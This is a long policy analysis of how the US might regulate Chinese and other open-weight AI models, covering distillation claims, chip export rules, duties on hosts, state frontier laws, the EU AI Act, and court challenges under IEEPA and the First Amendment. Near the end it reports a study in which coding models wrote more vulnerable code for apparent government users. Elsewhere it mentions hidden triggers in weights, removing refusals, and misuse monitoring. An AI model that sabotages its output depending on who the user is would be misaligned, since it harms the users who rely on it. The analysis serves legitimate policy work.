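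Some of the dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek had already released R1 in January 2025. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on outputs from these two models, but only after the period the agencies give. This may only be careless editing, but a sanctioned company's lawyers would point it out.

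The agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Fable to train Kimi K3. Fable was available for three days in June and again from July 1, so it had been available for about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. In that time, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have built the model on them.

It is also unclear how much distillation explains. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Even 10 billion tokens of American output would be

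10 billion / 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.07%

of that. This doesn't settle the matter, because developers use much less data in the final stages of training, when a model learns to reason and write code, and a few billion good examples could make a large difference there. But it does make "the core" of a company's development a hard claim to prove from token counts alone.

Treasury would also need a legal basis to impose sanctions. One candidate is the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and provides for sanctions over significant thefts of trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. A model's answers don't look much like trade secrets if any paying customer can read them. The government would have a better case where a company used false accounts to extract reasoning that the developer had hidden.

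The agencies' immediate recommendations are for American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, slightly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. These steps could make distillation more expensive without a dispute over sanctions. They might also annoy legitimate customers, who could get worse answers without knowing why.

By November, Treasury hadn't carried out its threat and US officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since 2025, so listing it again would achieve nothing. Only sanctions would add pressure, and an official who wants them because GLM-5.3 is dangerous should say so instead of relying on the distillation charge.

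### Cutting off computing power

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The most promising is computing power. Chinese developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train new models, and the best chips are American designs.

The United States already restricted sales of such chips to Chinese companies, including, as Mondaq explains, foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. But a Chinese developer could rent chips in another country's data center without importing any. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was using the cloud this way to get around the chip controls.

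On November 16, 2026, Commerce issued a rule to close this gap. VOA reports that American suppliers will need permission to sell advanced chips to data centers that let Chinese companies use more computing power than roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide. Suppliers also need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion. Data centers and exporters must investigate who owns their customers.

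Commerce attached the new requirement to the sale of the chips, which is a conventional export. It didn't rely on the June letter's theory that using something over the internet is itself an export. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict foreign adversaries' access to American technology through the cloud. The bill suggests that many in Congress doubt Commerce already has the power to do this.

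A rough calculation shows what the threshold allows. Suppose each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second, a plausible figure for a recent one. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the 2025 control on closed weights began, would then take

10²⁶ / (330 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or almost ten years. A Chinese developer that stays under the limit therefore can't train a frontier model in one data center, but it can still fine-tune models and serve customers. It might also rent a smaller amount from each of many data centers. Training across distant sites is slow and difficult, but Commerce should add up rentals by the same customer so that nobody has a reason to try.

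The rule will take time to have an effect. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licenses (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), which gives them until mid-February 2027. Chinese developers can also keep using the chips they already have and buy Chinese ones. They may legally get more American chips too, since Commerce moved sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China to case-by-case review in January 2026. Allowing those sales while restricting rentals makes sense only if Commerce keeps the sales small or thinks it can supervise them.

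The controls may not slow Chinese developers much. AISI's estimates show the gap in cyber skills shrinking while earlier chip restrictions were in force, though it might have shrunk faster without them. The House committee blames shortcomings in policy and enforcement, but still attributes the lag in China's models partly to weaker chips. Just Security takes the middle position that controls "may buy time" without determining who leads. Even a three-month delay would help defenders who spend it fixing software.

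The controls could also encourage Chinese developers to publish more models. A company that lacks the chips to serve customers around the world can still win users by letting them run its models on their own hardware. If so, Chinese models would be fewer or weaker, but more of them would be impossible to recall.

None of this affects GLM-5.3, which Z.ai has finished training. The November rule restricts Chinese customers, so a criminal in the United States can still rent American chips to run the model, even if Z.ai never gets another chip.

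## Placing duties on hosts and developers whatever the model's origin

Restrictions on developers from particular countries would not cover an equally capable model from, say, France. An origin-neutral rule would instead depend on what a model can do. It could apply to developers or to the companies that distribute their models. Hosts and repositories are the better place to start, because many of them are American even when the developer isn't.

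*Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) names Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks among the US companies that serve Chinese models on American chips. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. Each can switch off its own copy without asking DeepSeek.

### The proposal to make hosts guarantee security

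In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios reported this, citing one unnamed source. The order never appeared, so outsiders don't know what would have counted as a breach.

The word could cover very different events. If a host's servers leak customer records, the host is often liable already, under its contracts or ordinary negligence law. If the weights contain a hidden trigger, the host would be liable for a flaw that no test could have ruled out. If a criminal uses the hosted model to break into a hospital's systems, the host would be liable for its customer's crime.

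Some invented numbers show how this could backfire. Suppose a large cloud company makes $2 million a year from hosting GLM-5.3, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone uses its copy in an attack that does $500 million of damage. Its expected liability is

0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year,

so it would drop the model. A startup with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million, however much damage the attack does. Its expected liability is at most $100,000 a year, and it might happily take over the cloud company's customers. The model would then end up with hosts that have the least money for security, much as Dean Ball feared. Compulsory insurance would help, if any insurer were willing to sell it.

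The proposal also fits poorly with the administration's position on American developers. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states should not penalize AI developers when someone else uses their product to break the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). A possible defense is that a harmed hospital can sue an American developer but has little hope of collecting from a Chinese one, so the host has to be liable in the Chinese developer's place, though the host may have had no part in the model's design.

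A president also can't create a new right to sue by executive order unless a statute authorizes it. If that statute were IEEPA, the government would again have to show that a Chinese company still has an interest in weights it has given away.

A more workable law would make a host liable only if it had skipped specific precautions. A host that took them could then know in advance that it had done enough to avoid liability.

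### What hosts could do, and what it would cost

One precaution is to wait until a highly capable model has been tested before offering it. Federal testing currently leaves a gap because CAISI's agreements to test models before release are voluntary, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains, and the new federal framework won't subject open-weight models to testing, as officials told AI companies on August 4, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A source told Axios that companies take part in the framework to be in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. American hosts probably do care about their standing with the government.

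The computing for such a test is fairly cheap. Anthropic's researchers spent $20.40 on the session in which GLM-5.3 Flash built an exploit. At that price, 410 attempts would cost about $8,400. The full model costs more to run, and expert testers cost much more than the computing. CAISI could test each model once and publish the result, so 16 hosts don't have to repeat the test. It should test the weights with refusals removed, because users can remove the refusals themselves. Each host would then only have to show that its own filters work.

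The rule would also need a cutoff, but test results are noisy. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12.2% of 410 attempts, with a standard error of at least 1.6 points. If the cutoff were 10%, an equally capable model could pass as safe on a repeat of the test. A model close to the cutoff should get a second test.

Delaying a model's release is a bigger drawback than the test itself, and requiring a test before release may conflict with existing policy. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2 explicitly prohibits mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for AI models. A compulsory test before hosting looks a lot like preclearance. Trump could amend his order or Congress could override it. Alternatively, hosts could offer a new model immediately and withdraw it if it failed a test within, say, 30 days.

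National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross objects more broadly that any AI regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. That is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but it is less persuasive against a law that requires testing and lets CAISI choose the tests.

Hosts could also check who their customers are, as banks do. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe an earlier Commerce proposal that would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to collect identifying information from customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips relies on similar checks abroad. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data center vets its customers, and a data center's refusal to supply that information counts as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

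These checks would have to cover people who rent computers as well as those who pay for access to a model, since a renter can load any model he likes. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3 takes up about 753 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and

753 / 141 ≈ 5.3,

so six chips can hold the weights and an ordinary eight-chip server has room to run them.

Checking every customer who rents eight chips would inconvenience many students and startups. It would also miss people who use stolen identities or buy access through resellers, as the Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly did. It may help most after an attack, when investigators want to know who was using the server.

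Monitoring for misuse might have caught the malware found in Ukraine, because the malware relied on a hosted model. But attacks are rare, so most alarms are false. Suppose one session in 100,000 is part of an attack, and a filter flags 99% of those sessions and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would flag about ten attack sessions and 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take one person about 168 hours.

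Defenders would set off many of the false alarms because their work looks like hacking, as Hugging Face found in July. Monitoring also requires hosts to keep some customer data, a problem for hospitals and law firms that chose a host because it promised to keep none. Hosts could reduce both problems by monitoring only models above the capability cutoff and exempting vetted security teams.

The simplest duty for a repository is to remove a model when notified. Copyright law already works roughly this way, since websites generally avoid liability by taking down a file after the copyright owner complains. Notices about dangerous models should come only from a government agency, because competitors could otherwise use them against each other. The repository could find exact copies automatically by their hashes, but it would need to compare weights to find altered copies.

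Taking down GLM-5.3 itself would deprive legitimate users of it, while criminals could still download it from a Chinese site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. A takedown notice would do less harm if it covered only copies that someone has deliberately modified to remove the model's refusals. Some defenders want those copies too, but they could make their own or get them from a vetted host.

None of these duties would stop anyone who already has the weights and suitable hardware from running the model. That group includes intelligence services and well-funded criminals, but also banks and researchers who run their own copies to keep their data private.

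### What binds American developers now

Few binding federal rules apply specifically to American AI developers. The August framework is voluntary. Commerce had already stopped enforcing the export control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November chip rule formally deleted it, so Commerce would need to write a new rule to bring it back.

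On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and all six signatories are American. If one of them publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive. But that would punish a false statement, and a company could avoid liability by promising less.

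American developers must obey general laws. Commerce can send them an export-control letter, as it did to Anthropic, and federal customers can impose contract terms. Breaking into someone's computer is a crime whichever model the intruder uses and wherever it was developed. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) note that Trump's June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize such cases when they involve AI. The hacking law already applies to people with private copies of a model, but prosecutors can usually act only after an attack and have to find the attacker.

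### State laws and the case of Z.ai

The states have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and to report serious incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar requirements, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also charges large developers fees to pay for oversight, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version dropped third-party audits.

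Neither law exempts foreign companies. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) depend on the model and the developer's size. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the New York law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

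| Law or bill | Computing used in training | Size at which heavier duties begin | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
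| Federal FRONTIER Act (not passed) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order |

Z.ai probably falls below the state thresholds. It reported revenue of $142 million for the first half of 2026. If the second half is the same, the total will be

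2 × $142 million = $284 million,

well short of the $500 million that Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives for both states. Z.ai would need $358 million in the second half, about two and a half times as much as in the first, to reach it. The calculation also has to include any affiliates, such as a parent company that controls the developer. Alibaba, by contrast, is far above the threshold because its shopping and cloud businesses count, even though published tests put its models behind GLM-5.3 in cyber skills or don't compare them at all.

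A smaller developer would still owe some basic reports if its model exceeded the computing threshold, but GLM-5.3 may not. A standard estimate of training computation multiplies six by the number of weights the model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. Models of this size usually use only a fraction of their weights at a time. If GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of them and learned from 30 trillion tokens, which are plausible figures, its training took about

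6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

Z.ai's original training run used 7% of the threshold. The laws also count later training, but to reach the threshold Z.ai would have had to use about 13 times as much computation on that as on the original run. So a model that can build browser exploits may be outside both laws. Computing power was a convenient way to identify dangerous models when only the largest were dangerous, but it works less well now that smaller training runs can produce similar abilities.

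If Z.ai exceeded both thresholds and ignored its duties, a state attorney general could argue that selling subscriptions to Californians gives California courts jurisdiction over the company. That argument would be weaker if Z.ai only posted its weights for anyone to download. If the state won, it would still have to collect the civil penalty, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce it. The state could try to seize payments that American businesses owe Z.ai, such as any share of revenue from Amazon's cloud. A developer with no American income would have little for the state to seize.

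New York has set up an unusually direct form of supervision. According to Davis Polk, an office in the state's financial regulator will administer the RAISE Act and can enforce parts of it against large developers. The office could be useful against a foreign company that wants New York banks as customers, but it can do much less about other foreign companies.

### Federal preemption and the FRONTIER Act

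The administration wants to override many state AI laws but had not succeeded by late November. It had used an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states, so a court could still strike down one of the frontier laws. Developers have to obey these laws until that happens or Congress acts.

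Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a draft that used California's $500 million threshold and would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small companies.

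In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers any developer in "interstate or foreign commerce" and treats letting others copy a model as deployment. It could therefore cover a Chinese company that publishes weights for Americans to download.

The bill's size test also suits open-weight developers better than California's does, because a company that gives away its best product may have little revenue even if it spends heavily on research. Z.ai's first-half revenue alone exceeds the bill's $50 million threshold. It is less clear whether the company has spent $1 billion on AI development in three years.

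But the bill keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which GLM-5.3 may not meet. Commerce could raise that number by regulation but not lower it, so officials who discovered a dangerous model below the threshold would have to ask Congress to change the law. A better bill would let Commerce add a model based on published test results and give the developer a chance to dispute them.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order. That is much more than Anthropic got in June. However, these orders restrict a frontier developer, and the summary mentions no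 power over a separate host. If Commerce ordered Z.ai to stop deploying GLM-5.3, Z.ai could ignore the order and Together AI could argue that it didn't apply to hosts. Adding hosts to this part of the bill would make it far more useful against foreign models.

According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

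### The European approach

The EU AI Act shows how a government can put duties on developers it has no direct power over. It applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers outside the EU generally have to appoint an authorized representative inside it, who keeps the model's technical documents and answers the regulator's questions.

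The Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose a "systemic risk". Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash could qualify for the exemption, but the full GLM-5.3's license may not be open enough, because it requires large hosts to pass a security review before selling access to the model.

The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the rough estimate above, GLM-5.3 would be just below that line, and its later training could push it over. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its abilities and number of users. The developer of a designated model must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, although this last duty means little once the developer has published the weights.

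The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since 3% of Z.ai's $284 million revenue is about $8.5 million, its limit would be €15 million. That would be a serious fine for Z.ai, but the Commission would have the same difficulty as California in collecting it from a company in Beijing. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which would work against Z.ai's own service but would not delete copies that others already have.

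The United States could copy the representative requirement and enforce it through hosts. Large American hosts would be allowed to offer a model above the capability cutoff only if its developer had an agent in the United States to accept legal papers and pass on safety reports. Z.ai would have a reason to comply, since it wants customers on Amazon's cloud. A developer that only wanted people to download its weights could refuse, and its model would still be available everywhere except the large hosts.

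### Why the rule should cover Mistral too

The French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. If its next open-weight model were as good as GLM-5.3 at writing exploits, the ICTS rules still would not apply to it. Under an origin-neutral rule, a US host would have to check both models and monitor both for misuse.

Mistral would also be much easier to work with than Z.ai. It already has to follow the EU's rules, so American officials could accept the documents it prepares for the EU and perhaps the same test results. It also can't easily ignore a European regulator. If CAISI found a serious problem before release, American and French officials could ask Mistral to delay publication. Acting before release matters more than any penalty afterwards, because neither government could recall the weights once they were public.

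Treating allies equally also has a diplomatic advantage. France's president already resents Washington's control over American models, and would have much more to complain about if the United States applied a test to a French model but not to American ones.

American open-weight developers would also have to pass the test, which may be the main political difficulty. It could delay the American open models that the administration wants, while a Chinese developer could publish without waiting. A quick, publicly funded test would reduce this disadvantage, but American developers who follow the rules would still bear some of the burden.

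### Who would comply

The main objection to a ban also applies to these duties, which burden companies that obey the law but miss criminals who run their own copies. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs $24 an hour, or $576 a day. A criminal planning to extort millions from a hospital could afford to run GLM-5.3 privately on one.

But attackers often use whatever is convenient. The people behind the malware in Ukraine could presumably have rented a server, but they sent their requests to Hugging Face. If checks at American hosts forced such attackers to run models themselves, they would need more skill and would leave a record with whoever rented them the hardware. Some would move to a host abroad instead. The duties would also disrupt legitimate users less than a ban, because Airbnb could keep its customized Qwen and a hospital could keep using a Chinese model on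 an American server.

The value of these duties depends on how many attackers use hosted models, which no one has measured well. It therefore makes sense to start with monitoring and customer checks at the largest hosts, and only for models above the capability cutoff. Those hosts could report to CAISI how many accounts they close for attempted attacks and how many complaints they get from defenders. The government should drop the duties if the hosts find almost no attackers after a year. Finding many would be good grounds for extending the duties to smaller hosts and to companies that rent out the hardware.

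## Making a restriction survive in court

In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA, the emergency statute behind the ICTS rules and most sanctions, to try to ban two Chinese apps, TikTok and WeChat, from the United States. Judges blocked the restrictions before they took effect. Congress later passed a law against TikTok, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. Anyone drafting an order against a foreign AI model can learn from why the courts blocked the first attempt and upheld the second.

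A judge will usually start by asking whether the statute allows the order. If it doesn't, the government loses and the judge never has to interpret the Constitution.

### The exemption for informational materials

IEEPA lets the president prohibit dealings in foreign property, but not regulate, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994 to cover newer media such as CD-ROMs. An older exemption protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. Lawyers loosely call both exemptions the Berman Amendment, according to O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat*.

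The Commerce Department wrote its TikTok restrictions as limits on business services, barring American companies from distributing the app, hosting it or carrying its traffic. TikTok sued on September 18, 2020, the day Commerce published the restrictions. Nine days later, Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app store ban hours before it was to take effect, and in December he blocked the rest.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the government argued that it was only regulating deals between companies. Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked instead at the goals in the government's own documents, which were to stop Americans' data from reaching China and to stop Chinese propaganda from reaching Americans. Commerce had defined the data to include text, images, video and audio. Since these are informational materials, he held that the restrictions probably regulated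 such materials indirectly. By comparison, he said, the government might be able to shut down the New York Times for smuggling drugs, but it couldn't use IEEPA to cut off the paper's ink or web hosting in order to stop its news.

Three people who made a living from TikTok videos won a separate case, Marland v. Trump, in October. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2020) considered the restrictions' effect, not their purpose. The government warned that this would create an "IEEPA-free zone", and Judge Wendy Beetlestone replied that Congress had created one. In *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, Jeydel and Egan (2021) call her injunction extraordinary.

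The two approaches could lead to different results for an AI model. Under Nichols's approach, an order that cites only security has a better chance of surviving than one that also cites propaganda. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government claims more often than American models do, but including that finding in an order would give the challenger evidence. Under Beetlestone's approach, an order that stopped Americans from receiving informational materials would fail regardless of its wording.

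Neither decision binds other courts, and both were preliminary. The government appealed, but President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021 and no appeals court ruled on the exemption.

### Whether weights are informational materials

No court has decided whether the exemption covers model weights. Its text helps the challenger, because it covers information in any format and its list of examples is not exhaustive. A file of weights is information in the ordinary sense. The government would reply that the listed examples, such as films, posters and news feeds, are things people read or watch. Nobody reads GLM-5.3's 753 billion numbers, and most people who download them want to run the model.

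The closest precedent is the criminal case against Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer who supplied software to Iranian customers. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the government could regulate material made to one buyer's specifications, but not material mass-produced in a standard form. Published weights look more like mass-produced material, since everyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the same files, while a chatbot's answers look more like custom work, because the model writes each one for a particular user. On this reading, the president has more power over Z.ai's hosted service than over its published weights, even though the weights generally pose the greater danger from exploits.

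The exemption for personal communications is less likely to protect a paid chatbot. In the TikTok case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read "anything of value" as value that passes between the participants in a conversation. A subscriber pays the developer for the chatbot's answers, so value passes between them. A free chatbot is harder to classify. A court might also doubt that a conversation with software is a personal communication.

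The government has a better argument for restricting exports than imports. IEEPA excludes some export-controlled material from the exemption, but it has no matching exclusion for imports, which include downloads of Chinese models.

Commerce could issue a rule declaring that weights are not informational materials, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Even before that decision, Judge Nichols rejected part of a Treasury regulation that narrowed the exemption.

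### What the tariff ruling changes

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court issued a narrow holding in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. Six justices agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them.

The ruling leaves the government's basic power to ban foreign products mostly intact. The majority named blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows. The dissent, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda*, said nobody disputed that a president could embargo all imports from a country. But the majority declined to define the limits of the power, and the case didn't involve informational materials.

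Less conventional measures now carry more legal risk. A fee on every American company that hosts a Chinese model would look much like a tariff. Requiring hosts to isolate the model from the internet probably still counts as regulating its use. Requiring hosts to compensate hacking victims falls between the two, because it isn't a tax but doesn't clearly match any of the nine actions that IEEPA lists.

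A challenger could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the government needs clear permission from Congress to use an extraordinary power. Chief Justice Roberts relied on it in the tariff case, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute. Roberts stressed that tariffs belong to Congress's taxing power, and he left open how the doctrine applies to other powers over foreign affairs. So the doctrine would not necessarily defeat a ban on Chinese models, but a judge may hesitate to read a 1977 sanctions law as allowing the government to forbid millions of Americans to run software on their own computers.

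### Weights as speech

If the statute allows the order, the challenger can argue that it violates the First Amendment. The best precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a license to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code was protected speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and no new ruling on the point followed. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit also held that source code was protected, in a suit by Peter Junger, a law professor. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

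Both cases concerned code that people write and read, and no court has decided whether model weights are speech. A training process sets the weights, and no one can learn much by reading them directly. But researchers study weights with software, alter them and publish what they find, so for them weights are much like a scientific dataset. A court could accept that publishing weights to share research is expression and still allow the government to regulate what the model does when someone runs it.

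It is also unclear whether the model's answers are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, that a chatbot's output was protected. But even if the model isn't a speaker, its users may have a right to receive its answers.

This right matters because the foreign developer probably can't bring the case itself. The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) repeats the rule that foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights in what they do abroad. Z.ai therefore has no First Amendment right to publish from Beijing, but an American researcher who wants the files can sue. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda mailed from abroad. Making Americans apply for permission to download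 Chinese models would resemble that requirement.

The comparison with Lamont is limited because Congress had singled out the mail in that case for its political message, while an order against GLM-5.3 could be about hacking. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Open Source For You, says a ban on Chinese open-weight models could raise speech issues. Existing law doesn't establish much more than that.

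The WeChat case came closer to protecting a whole service. In September 2020 Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge in San Francisco, blocked the ban because many Chinese-speaking Americans had no real substitute for the app. She found considerable evidence of a general threat from China but little evidence that banning WeChat for everyone would address it. American users of a Chinese chatbot would have a weaker claim because they can switch to another without losing touch with their families, though researchers who study Chinese models have no substitute for them.

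### How the reason for an order determines the test

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure, and it often loses if a less restrictive measure would have worked. Laws that restrict speech regardless of its content get intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Such a law can survive even if a milder alternative exists.

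In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to protect the data of 170 million Americans. The government could rely on reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, without proving that China had already used this data. The D.C. Circuit (2024) had upheld the same law under strict scrutiny, so a restriction backed by a strong record can survive either test. But Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral, and the Court stressed that a law targeting any other speaker would need separate consideration.

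The choice of test would matter more for AI models, where the evidence is thinner. Suppose Commerce barred American hosts from offering a Chinese model because testers found that it wrote insecure code. The order might survive intermediate scrutiny if the flaw was serious and hard to fix. But a host could probably defeat it under strict scrutiny by showing that reviewing the code before use would be enough.

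An order about data should get the more lenient test, and an order about propaganda would probably get the stricter one. It is less clear which test would apply to an order about hacking ability. The Court contrasted the TikTok law with laws that regulate speech based on its "function or purpose", and a limit on models that write exploits might be such a law. If so, a rule that treated French and Chinese models alike because of their hacking ability could face a stricter test than a rule against Chinese services that collect data. The government would reply that it is regulating a tool, not an idea. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* notes that laws that burden speech only incidentally usually face a lower level of scrutiny. Duties on hosts, such as monitoring for attacks, are easier to defend than a ban because users can still get the model's answers.

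### Why the TikTok argument fails for a model on an American machine

TikTok sent data about its users to a company subject to Chinese law, but a copy of GLM-5.3 running on a hospital's own server sends nothing to Z.ai. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a restriction has to advance the government's interest, and banning the hospital's copy would not make any data safer.

The TikTok law was also a conditional ban. The app could stay if ByteDance, its Chinese owner, gave up control of the American business. The Court relied on this in finding that the law was not too broad. An American company that runs a Chinese model's weights on its own machines has already separated the model from its developer, so a ban on American hosting would forbid something close to what Congress offered TikTok.

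The government could instead defend the ban as a way to prevent attacks. It wouldn't lose merely because criminals abroad kept their copies, since the Court lets Congress address a problem one part at a time. But the government would have to explain how taking the model from law-abiding users would reduce attacks. The malware found in Ukraine in 2025 offers some support, but it is better evidence for monitoring at hosts than for banning downloads.

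### Notice, evidence and reasons

A court can strike down an order that is lawful in substance if the government used a faulty procedure to issue it. The main precedent on notice is Ralls v. CFIUS. Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them in 2012. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls should have received notice, the unclassified evidence against it, and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could withhold classified evidence.

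An American host would have a good claim to the same treatment, because an order could destroy its contracts and the value of its customized models. A foreign developer with no property or presence in the United States generally has no due process rights, though Z.ai could point to its business on Amazon's cloud. The ordinary ICTS procedure gives the parties 30 days to respond, which satisfies much of what Ralls requires as long as Commerce shares its unclassified evidence. A letter backed only by verbal evidence, like the one Anthropic received in June, would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge if Commerce sent it to a host without a real emergency.

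Secret evidence is also risky when the government's whole case depends on it. The Supreme Court decided the TikTok case on the public record alone, and Justice Gorsuch wrote that the Court had "no business" considering evidence that TikTok's lawyers couldn't see. CAISI's published tests of GLM-5.3 are therefore more useful in court than a classified report that reaches the same conclusion.

Agencies also have to explain their decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). In both 2020 TikTok cases, the government argued that courts couldn't review its IEEPA restrictions under the APA, and both judges disagreed. Nichols found that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily because it never considered an obvious alternative. ByteDance was negotiating a sale of TikTok's American business, and Commerce's memorandum said a complete sale could resolve the risk. Yet the restrictions would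 have taken effect even if the sale had gone through.

For an AI model, the obvious alternative is American hosting. Nichols was unsure whether letting the American company Oracle host TikTok's data would have fully solved the problem, since ByteDance would still have developed the app. But with published weights, the American host controls the running copy. Commerce would have to explain in its original decision why that control isn't enough, because its lawyers can't supply new reasons later.

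A restriction also has to fit the evidence for it. Open Source For You describes a Booz Allen Hamilton study in which Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. Booz Allen said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional. The study is a fair reason to keep those models out of government coding work, but a poor one to stop a translator from using them.

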